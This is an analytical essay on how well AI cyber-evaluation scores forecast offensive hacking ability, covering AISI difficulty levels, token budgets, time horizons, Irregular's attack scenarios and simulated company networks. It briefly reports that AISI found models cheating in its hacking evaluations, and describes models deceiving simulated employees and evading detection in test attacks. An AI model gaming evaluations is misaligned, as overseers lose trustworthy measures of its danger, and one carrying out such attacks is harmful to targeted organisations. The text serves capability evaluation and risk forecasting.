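AISI's definition of "apprentice" varies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses less than one year of experience, while its 2024 tests use one to three years, as the table does. The definition shouldn't affect the scores, because specialists assign each task to a level directly, but it does affect what a score means. A model that solves half the apprentice tasks might be halfway to matching someone in their first year of work, or someone in their third.

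In the joint US and UK test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whoever built or adapted a task proposed its difficulty ratings, and a researcher at the UK institute then adjusted them to make them consistent across the suite (US AISI, 2024). Each task got a separate rating for every type of skill it needed. For example, one task required the model to break out of a "chroot jail", which confines a program to one part of a computer's file system. The raters put this task at apprentice level for exploiting flaws but at non-expert level for network skills.

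AISI's rating scale also has two levels above expert, for the skills of moderately resourced and well-resourced states. The 2024 suite had no tasks at those levels, so a perfect score would not have reached the top of the scale.

### The two lowest levels in 2024

The Sonnet test allowed a rough check of whether success falls smoothly from one difficulty level to the next. AISI gave each model ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if at least one attempt worked.

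| Model | Non-expert tasks solved (of 29) | Apprentice tasks solved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 82% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 90% | 36% |

GPT-4o's zero at apprentice level could come from a smooth decline, even though it looks like a sharp break. The two Claude models' odds of solving a task fell by factors of 11 and 16 from non-expert to apprentice level. If GPT-4o's odds fell by a similar factor, it would have had a 6 to 9% chance of solving each apprentice task. At that rate, it would have failed all 14 about a third of the time.

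These scores rest on very few tasks. With 14 apprentice tasks, one more success adds seven percentage points. The joint US AISI and UK AISI report on o1, published a month later, shows how easily such scores can shift. It gives o1's apprentice score as 46% in the summary and 36% in the results section. The suite had only two expert tasks at the time. A model with a 10% chance of solving each would have failed both about 80% of the time, so the 2024 results revealed almost nothing about expert performance.

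### How far each level lagged

AISI's later charts use average success instead of the best of ten attempts, so their figures are lower. The table lists the main milestones by model release date. The figures up to 2025 come from AISI's trends report. For April 2026, the expert score comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the approximate apprentice score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

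| Model release | Average success of the best models |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Above 20% on non-expert tasks |
| Late 2023 | Below 9% on apprentice tasks |
| Late 2024 | Above 20% on apprentice tasks |
| April to June 2025 | First success on an expert task |
| July to September 2025 | 50% on apprentice tasks |
| April 2026 | About 85% on apprentice tasks, 73% on expert tasks |

Models reached 20% success on apprentice tasks two years after they did on non-expert tasks. The true lag may have been longer, because the charts start with models from November 2022. A forecaster in late 2024 who expected each further level to take another two years would have predicted 20% success on practitioner tasks in late 2026 and on expert tasks in late 2028. Mythos Preview reached 73% success on expert tasks more than two and a half years before late 2028.

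The lag shrank a lot. Models passed 50% on expert tasks no more than nine months after they did on apprentice tasks, although there is a whole level between the two. Once models had begun to solve expert tasks, their success also rose faster, from zero to 73% in about a year, while success on apprentice tasks took almost two years to rise from below 9% to 50%.

A forecast based on earlier results at the same level would have been more accurate. The odds of success on apprentice tasks rose about tenfold between late 2023 and the summer of 2025. At that pace, the best model of April 2026 would have succeeded about 70% of the time. Mythos Preview succeeded about 85% of the time, so the forecast would have been noticeably too low, but this error is far smaller than being years off about expert tasks.

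One possible reason for the shrinking lag is that models improved at working independently. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming. Better autonomy should help most on tasks with many steps, which are more common at the higher levels.

AISI's token limits also made the lag look shorter. It capped non-expert and apprentice attempts at 2.5 million tokens but allowed up to 50 million on practitioner and expert tasks. With the larger budget, models might have reached 50% on apprentice tasks earlier, which would lengthen the lag. The date of the first expert success is also uncertain. Unless AISI ran older models on the expert tasks it added later, an earlier model might have been able to solve some of them.

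### Similar on easy tasks, far apart on expert tasks

The different token budgets also produce an odd pattern in Mythos Preview's scores. The Decoder gives approximate figures for the first three levels.

| Level | Mythos Preview's average success | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | About 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | About 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | About 93% | 50 million |
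| Expert | 73% | 50 million |

The model did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, which are supposed to be easier. The most likely explanation is that the practitioner tasks had a budget 20 times as large. A slope calculated across all four rows would be unreliable, because the drop from apprentice to expert would probably be steeper if both levels had the same budget.

Three other models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were in the same leading group as Mythos Preview on the two lower levels. At expert level, the leading models were much further apart. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports these results from a later AISI test:

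| Model | Average success on expert tasks | Successes if there were 105 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

The last column is inferred from the four percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts. That total would fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. If the test did have 21 expert tasks, it had many more than the eight in the 70-task version. GPT-5.5 would lead Mythos Preview by only three successes, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 by 20, which is as many attempts as AISI makes at four tasks.

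Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 scored similarly on apprentice tasks but differed by 16 percentage points on expert ones. Saturation on the easier levels limits what their scores can predict. A model that solves 95% of the 18 non-expert tasks can gain only about one more, and that task may be faulty. Practitioner tasks, at 93%, also left little room for improvement. A high score on the easier levels can show that a model isn't bad at everything, but not whether it would solve half or three quarters of the expert tasks.

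Mythos Preview has two published expert scores, 73% from AISI's first test and 68.6% from the later comparison. The difference is plausibly due to a change in the set of tasks or to chance. Out of 105 attempts, 73% would be 77 successes, only five more than in the later comparison. AISI received a newer version of the model after the first test, but that is unlikely to explain the lower score because the newer version was better at hacking.

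The two versions of Mythos Preview also confused comparisons with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index and counts each of AISI's levels as a separate test. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 on this index. The version that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI argues that many people missed this gap because several of the tests they first used to compare the models were nearly saturated. The gap became clear when researchers released harder tests of exploit development.

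Some successes may also reflect cheating rather than hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If models cheat more often at one level than at another, the apparent slope would be distorted.

### How a token budget can look like a skill limit

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens to solve tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These averages vary a lot, but they imply that a budget of 2.5 million tokens starts to cut attempts short at around an hour of human work. Models would then get a full attempt at easy tasks but not at many hard ones, so their success would appear to drop suddenly at the higher levels even if their skill declined smoothly.

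AISI and Irregular tested the effect directly by giving older and newer models much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. To show how this could affect a risk assessment, AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. A tester using the smaller budget might conclude that the model had barely begun to solve such tasks.

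The newer models gained more from the extra tokens than the older ones did, which supports the Lyptus researchers' suspicion that small budgets understate the rate of progress. A single attempt at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, though the cost adds up over many tasks and repeated attempts.

### The 80% time horizon

AISI also calculates time horizons from expert working time, as Peters and Lyptus did, but focuses on the 80% horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

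In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

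A model with a two-hour horizon needs three doublings to reach two working days (16 hours). That would take two years at the original rate and 14 months at the revised one. The revised doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks.

These figures give a very rough estimate of the slope for hacking tasks. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of just over an hour. If Sonnet 4.5 had about the same horizon, its chance of success fell from 80% to 50% as tasks became almost four times as long, so its log-odds of success fell by about 0.7 with each doubling of task length. With this slope, a model that solves 90% of five-minute tasks would solve about 7% of eight-hour tasks. The true figure could be several times higher, because the two horizons come from different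 estimates and may not belong to equally strong models.

The slope of the newest models is much harder to estimate because they rarely fail on the longest tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI has timed people on few of these six. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth in every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

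Solving all six tasks is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that would solve 61% of tasks of this length would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. A perfect score therefore can't establish that the model's 80% horizon is longer than eight hours, or show where its success rate would start to fall.

The token budget adds to the uncertainty. AISI estimates that raising it from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increases the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The larger budget also makes the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper. But a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite, so it relies on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data. In an earlier post, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

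The time horizons and the difficulty levels also give different results for the hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the tasks of eight hours or more, yet failed about 29% of its attempts at expert tasks. If both results come from the same suite, most of these failures must have been on shorter tasks. Some tasks apparently require expert skill without taking an expert very long, perhaps because they depend on rare knowledge or an unusual idea. A forecaster who looked only at working time would have thought that GPT-5.5 could solve nearly every task in the suite.

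Even a good forecast of average performance can be wrong about particular tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI compared leading closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The results could show whether two models with similar scores at all four levels also did equally well on a longer attack. AISI used the 70-task version with five attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

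At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The expert level alone would be weak evidence, since it has only eight tasks and each one counts for 12.5 percentage points. But AISI also found the models about equal when it used the full suite and 50 million tokens per task.

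On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 fell further behind. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, showed a larger gap. On the narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best hacking models even at release.

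Someone who had seen only the four-level scores would have expected GLM-5.2 to match Opus 4.6 on the network too. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, although the others gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

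AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part of the test measured whether models could write exploits that run an attacker's code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading US models did in 20. Those US models may have been stronger than the February models that GLM-5.2 had matched, so part of the gap may reflect several more months of progress.

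## Irregular: single tasks compared with complete attack scenarios

GLM-5.2 matched older closed models on AISI's narrow tasks but fell behind them on a simulated network. Irregular, the firm that developed SOLVE, tests these abilities separately with two private test suites. Each of its Atomic Tasks tests a single skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a compiled program. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a complete multistage attack. Irregular has run both suites on a series of OpenAI models, and the results show how well scores on single skills predict scores on complete attacks.

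### The two suites

Atomic Tasks cover network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools.

In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular builds each scenario by analyzing a real incident, drawing an attack tree that maps the possible routes to the attacker's goal and what each step requires, and then creating a new network that offers those routes. In some scenarios, the model has to deceive simulated employees or extract a password from a recorded meeting. Monitoring tools can react to what the model does. A model can therefore choose a wrong route or make its situation worse, which matters much less in a short task.

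To rate these scenarios, Irregular extended SOLVE, which covers only finding and exploiting flaws, into SOLVE+. An evaluator splits the scenario into steps and scores each one for five abilities: finding flaws, writing exploits, gathering intelligence, staying hidden and deceiving people. SOLVE's smooth maximum combines these into a score for the step, and then combines the steps. The evaluator scores planning once, for the whole scenario. If *O* is the planning score and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores of the *n* steps, then:

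SOLVE+ score = *O*/5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

Irregular demonstrates this on a ten-step attack modeled on APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scores 3.4, so every step is in the "easy" band, but the whole scenario scores 5.4, which is "medium". Planning adds 0.8 points and the other nine steps add about 1.2.

Planning can add at most two points, which Irregular calls its current best estimate of the limit. Like SOLVE, SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people. An expert who can do every step may easily remember what happened an hour earlier, but a model may lose that information, so SOLVE+ could understate how hard long scenarios are for models.

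### Did the easier tasks give warning?

Around the end of 2025, Irregular published success rates on Atomic Tasks for the previous 18 months. Success on easy and medium tasks rose steadily. Success on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then climbed to roughly 60% by late fall. The hard tasks require advanced skills, such as combining several flaws or figuring out how an undocumented protocol works.

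Extending the hard-task curve in June 2025 would have led to a prediction of more failures. The easy and medium curves were a better guide because they showed that models were improving at the same kinds of work, but a forecast based on them would still have been too slow. If "near zero" means 2%, reaching 60% multiplied the odds of success on hard tasks by about 73. If success on easy tasks had risen from 10% to 90% over the 18 months, which is close to the largest rise a test can show before it saturates, the odds would have multiplied by 81. At that pace, success on hard tasks would have reached 60% around the end of 2026, but it took only about five months.

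The hard-task curve may rest on very few tasks. Irregular later tested GPT-5.4 on five hard Atomic Tasks, and if the curve used a similar number, a rise from zero to 60% is a gain of three tasks. The models and scaffolds also changed between points, since each point averages the strongest models of the time, run with the scaffolds of the time. Irregular attributes the rise partly to better scaffolds and tools, and partly to better reasoning and training data. A new scaffold could raise every model's score at once, which would look like a sudden gain in the models' skill.

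### Could the scoring have caused the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in AI performance come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each symbol right independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting a whole string of *L* symbols right is *p*^*L*. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 90%, the chance of ten correct symbols rises from 0.1% to 11% to 35%, so steady improvement on each symbol looks like a long period of failure followed by a breakthrough. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of GPT-3 models seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the improvement was smooth when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers.

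Atomic Tasks are also scored all-or-nothing, so a model that completes most of an exploit but doesn't get the flag scores zero. This could explain part of the jump. If a hard task has five independent steps, a 2% success rate means the model completes each step 46% of the time, and a 60% success rate means 90%. The odds of completing the whole task rise 73-fold, but the odds of completing a single step rise only 11-fold. With ten steps, the odds of completing a single step rise ninefold.

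All-or-nothing scoring could therefore explain much of the jump, but probably not all of it. The odds of success on AISI's apprentice tasks took almost two years to rise tenfold, and models would have had to make similar progress on the steps of Irregular's hard tasks in about five months. If their success rate in mid-2025 was below 2%, they improved even faster.

Even if the underlying progress was smooth, a forecaster could have used it to make predictions only with scores for the individual steps. The all-or-nothing score is still the better measure of danger, since an attacker gains little from a mostly finished exploit.

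### Strong on single tasks, no complete attacks

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex often succeeded at single tasks but completed no full attack scenario. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the model gives average success rates of 86% on network tasks, 72% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 53% on evasion. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, gives rates of 79%, 80% and 49%, again with no scenario completed. Someone who had seen only the single-task scores would probably have expected the models to complete at least a few scenarios.

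Irregular's explanation is that models could carry out individual steps but couldn't manage a long operation. A long attack can take thousands of commands, and the model has to keep them directed at the goal. It also has to remember the layout of the network, what it has already tried and how each system responded, even as its working memory fills up. It has to notice when a route fails and choose another. GPT-5.3-Codex often found a plausible way into the network, but it lost track over several stages or failed to adapt when an assumption proved wrong.

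A real hacking campaign disclosed in 2025, GTG-1002, had a similar division of labor. The attackers used an AI model for reconnaissance and exploit development, but people chose the targets, checked the model's work and made the key decisions.

Poor planning may not explain the whole gap, because an attack with several steps fails if any one step fails. The scaffold may also have contributed, since GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's own Codex software, while Irregular had tested the two GPT-5.2 models in its own scaffold. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers then had to restart it.

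### How long the gap lasted

The next model in the series, GPT-5.4 Thinking, solved five of the 11 scenarios, according to OpenAI, while the older GPT-5.2 had solved one. Irregular published the later results in *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and its report on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success on scenarios |
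|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | More than GPT-5.4 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios. GPT-5.4, which came out before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5System Card* (2026), dated April 23, solved five less than 11 weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex's release. The single-task scores did not reflect this improvement. GPT-5.4's were within five percentage points of GPT-5.3-Codex's in every family, and its evasion score was lower. A forecaster who relied on these scores would have overestimated how well GPT-5.3-Codex would do on the scenarios and, after correcting for that mistake, would have underestimated GPT-5.4.

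The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 averaged 11% over all 11 scenarios, which means it succeeded in about 24% of its attempts at the five it could solve. If GPT-5.3-Codex had been equally good and had made three attempts at each of those five, the probability of it failing all 15 would have been less than 2%. Either GPT-5.4 was better at managing long attacks or its test setup suited it better.

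OpenAI's own cyber ranges ranked the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-5.3-Codex passing 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 passing 11. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, which can favor an unreliable model. A difference of one scenario is also too small to show which model was better. Still, it is striking that GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of OpenAI's multi-stage attacks but none of Irregular's.

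Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still found that the model did worse when it had to reason coherently over long sequences. Later models were more reliable: on the scenarios that each model could solve at all, the average success rate was about 24% for GPT-5.4, 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66% for GPT-6 Astra. Over all scenarios, Astra averaged 59%, close to the 60% that leading models had averaged on hard Atomic Tasks in late fall 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates Astra's release to September 3, so by this measure models reached a similar success rate on complete attacks about ten months later than on hard single tasks. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure averages several models and the later one is for a single, very strong model.

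By the time of GPT-5.5, scores on two of the three single-task families were already near the maximum, so they could not rise much further when Astra later improved on complete attack scenarios.

All six models scored between 48% and 56% on evasion, and the differences are too small to show a trend. Scores for the same model also varied between comparisons. GPT-5.2-Codex's network score fell from 79% to 68% when Irregular reran it for a later comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol's evasion score fell from 56% to 51% in the comparison with Astra. Astra failed two of the 22 Atomic Tasks in every attempt, and both must have been evasion tasks, because it had perfect scores in the other two families. Its weakness at evasion didn't stop it from solving nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

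The evasion tasks may also explain why GPT-5.4 solved all five hard Atomic Tasks but only 14 of 17 medium ones. SOLVE has no component for staying hidden, so it may rate some evasion tasks as easier than they are.

The gap between single tasks and complete scenarios lasted longer for open-weight models. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's on single tasks, but was less reliable. It solved no scenarios, while Opus 4.6 did better on them. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but then failed to carry the attack further. AISI found the same weakness with its own tasks and networks, so it is unlikely to be specific to Irregular's test.

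### Beam's results by difficulty band

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, and tested it on 50 of Irregular's challenges. Forty were Atomic Tasks and ten came from CyScenarioBench. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with other models at each level of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by the models in general | Solved by Beam |
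|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | All or nearly all, for most models | 9 |
| Medium | 21 | Half to two thirds | About half |
| Hard | 14 | 1 to 6 | Second-highest number of any model |
| Expert | 1 | Solved by one model | Not solved |

A smooth decline would produce numbers similar to those in Reflection, which writes that the models' success rate "collapses" on the harder scenarios. A model that solves 13 of the 14 easy challenges has odds of success of 13 to 1. If it solves 60% of the medium ones, its odds fall to 1.5 to 1, a drop by a factor of almost nine. After another drop of the same size, it would solve about two of the 14 hard challenges, which is within the range that Reflection found. This forecast needs the medium results, however, because the models solved nearly all of the easy challenges.

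The hard band may also mix hard single tasks with complete attack scenarios, which Reflection describes as considerably harder than the Atomic Tasks. If all ten scenarios were in the hard and expert bands, those bands would contain only five Atomic Tasks, the same as the number of hard Atomic Tasks in GPT-5.4's test. The drop from medium to hard would then be largely due to the change from single tasks to complete attacks.

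Beam solved fewer easy challenges than most models but more hard ones than all except one. Its easy results alone would have ranked it near the bottom. Chance may be part of the reason. If Beam were as good at easy challenges as a model that solved 13 of them, a gap of at least four would still occur about one time in six. Reflection had not tuned its scaffold for hacking, which may also have lowered Beam's score on the easy challenges.

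Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", partly because the model was no more capable than comparable open-weight models. It acknowledged that a better scaffold would probably raise Beam's scores, but argued that the scores dropped too much from medium to hard challenges for this to change its assessment. The jump in scenario results from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 is a reason to doubt that argument, since the two models were released weeks apart and had almost the same single-task scores.

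## Cyber ranges: attacks on simulated company networks

Irregular's scenario results consist mainly of success rates, which don't show how far a failed attack got. On its cyber ranges, AISI also counts the steps a model completes, so its results are more useful for understanding why models that do well on single tasks fail at whole attacks.

The range with the most published results is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with four subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. The attacker starts with access to the network, AISI planted the weaknesses, and nobody defends the machines.

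### The arithmetic of chains

If an attack has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. An attack that stops at the first failure will complete *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n* steps on average. For 32 steps, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
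| 97% | 38% | 20 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A model that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes the attack almost four times as often as one that succeeds at 95%. On a test of 50 single steps, we would expect the better model to solve only two more than the other, and chance could easily hide that difference. Small differences near the top of an easy test can therefore correspond to large differences on a long attack.

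Models that pass single tasks but fail complete attacks may therefore just fail slightly too often at each step, rather than plan badly.

### Where the April runs stopped

We can check this explanation against the results of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model had finished three of its ten runs and completed 22 steps on average.

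If every step were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and the model would have completed about 18 steps on average, four fewer than it did. The difference comes from the failed runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged almost 18 steps each, compared with the 12 or so expected if steps were equally hard.

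So the model tended to fail later than the simple formula predicts. There were only seven failed runs, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, shows a similar pattern. It averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs. If all the steps were equally hard, a model with that average should finish about two runs in ten. The most likely explanation is that the early steps were easy for both models and a few later ones stopped them.

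A single hard step could explain Mythos Preview's results. A model that passes the 20th step 35% of the time and each of the other 31 steps 99.5% of the time would finish 30% of its runs and complete 22 steps on average. Other combinations of success rates fit the data too, so this doesn't show that the 20th step was the obstacle.

Forecasts should account for whether failures are spread out or concentrated. A model has to improve at everything to finish more often if its failures are spread evenly, but if one step causes most of them, learning that step is enough. In the example above, raising the hard step's success rate from 35% to 70% would double the finish rate from 30% to 60%. The model's score on a test of general hacking skill might barely change, because the step would be one task among many.

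### Retries and token budgets

The formula also assumes that a model gets one try at each step. On a range, it can usually try again, so multiplying first-try success rates can greatly underestimate its chance of finishing the attack. If each try succeeds 60% of the time, a model with one try per step has about a one in 13 million chance of completing 32 steps. With four independent tries per step, the chance is 44%, and with six it is 88%.

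Retrying a step is also much more efficient than restarting the attack, because the model keeps its progress. But retries help only if a later try has a real chance of succeeding, and a model that doesn't know how to do something may fail at it a hundred times. In METR's data on software tasks, repeated attempts usually had the same outcome, which suggests that such repeated failure is common.

Each retry uses tokens, so the token budget limits how many retries a model gets. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and the models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developer's advertised prices.

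McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examine how much larger budgets help on seven benchmarks, two of them about hacking. The benefit varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 12 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 12 percentage points |
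| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |

On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having leveled off if the last doubling of its token budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points.

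The two models that leveled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, a later version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 apparently lacked the skill to get further. The later Mythos Preview leveled off at a high average number of steps, but below 32. The April version was still gaining at 100 million tokens, so the newer one seems to have completed the steps it could before the budget ran out and then made no more progress. This is better evidence that some steps are hard than the ten April runs are, because a model with a fair chance at every remaining step would have kept advancing. A better scaffold or different instructions might still have got it further.

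McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer and older models on hacking challenges, counting a challenge as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more challenges within reach and solved them more reliably, and both gains were larger on harder challenges. This is partly because older models had already solved many of the easy challenges, which left little room for improvement. Even so, gains on easy challenges would have been a poor guide to gains on hard ones, as they were at AISI's four difficulty levels.

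### A newer version and a second range

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range focused on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the sections of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. A forecaster who treated the April failure as a limit of the model would have been wrong within weeks, even though no new model had been released.

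The improvement on The Last Ones, from three finished runs to six, is less certain. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. Such counts are also coarse, because with ten runs, a single run changes the finish rate by ten percentage points. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports two finished runs out of ten, while AISI's May post reports three.

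GPT-5.5 finished half as many runs as the newer Mythos Preview, although it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance.

A forecast based on time horizons from AISI's shorter tasks would have been too high. AISI estimated that with 50 million tokens, the leading models could do 14-hour tasks 80% of the time. If their log-odds of success fall by 0.7 with each doubling of task length, the rough slope from AISI's earlier figures, they should complete a 20-hour attack about 74% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded 60% of the time and GPT-5.5 30%, even with twice as many tokens. Chance could explain Mythos Preview's lower result, but GPT-5.5's is hard to explain that way. The gap may come from an error in the 14-hour estimate, which was itself an extrapolation, rather than from networks being especially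 difficult.

### Zero Energy

AISI concluded in April that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ranges, and on December 1, 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. The model received no guidance beyond its goal, which was to gain administrator control over the research part of the network.

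AISI tested three OpenAI models. The table combines figures from Constantin and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

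An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. News reports featured the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. The median run used 73.1 million tokens (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. Success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models either, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time, so speed and cost remain informative after a range is saturated.

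Memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation for these results. AISI had never used the range before, and the models had no internet access.

### How surprising was the jump?

AISI said after the result that it had expected Zero Energy to last longer, so we don't know how confident it was beforehand or what date it had in mind. But the range took five months of work, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, which suggests that the surprise was real.

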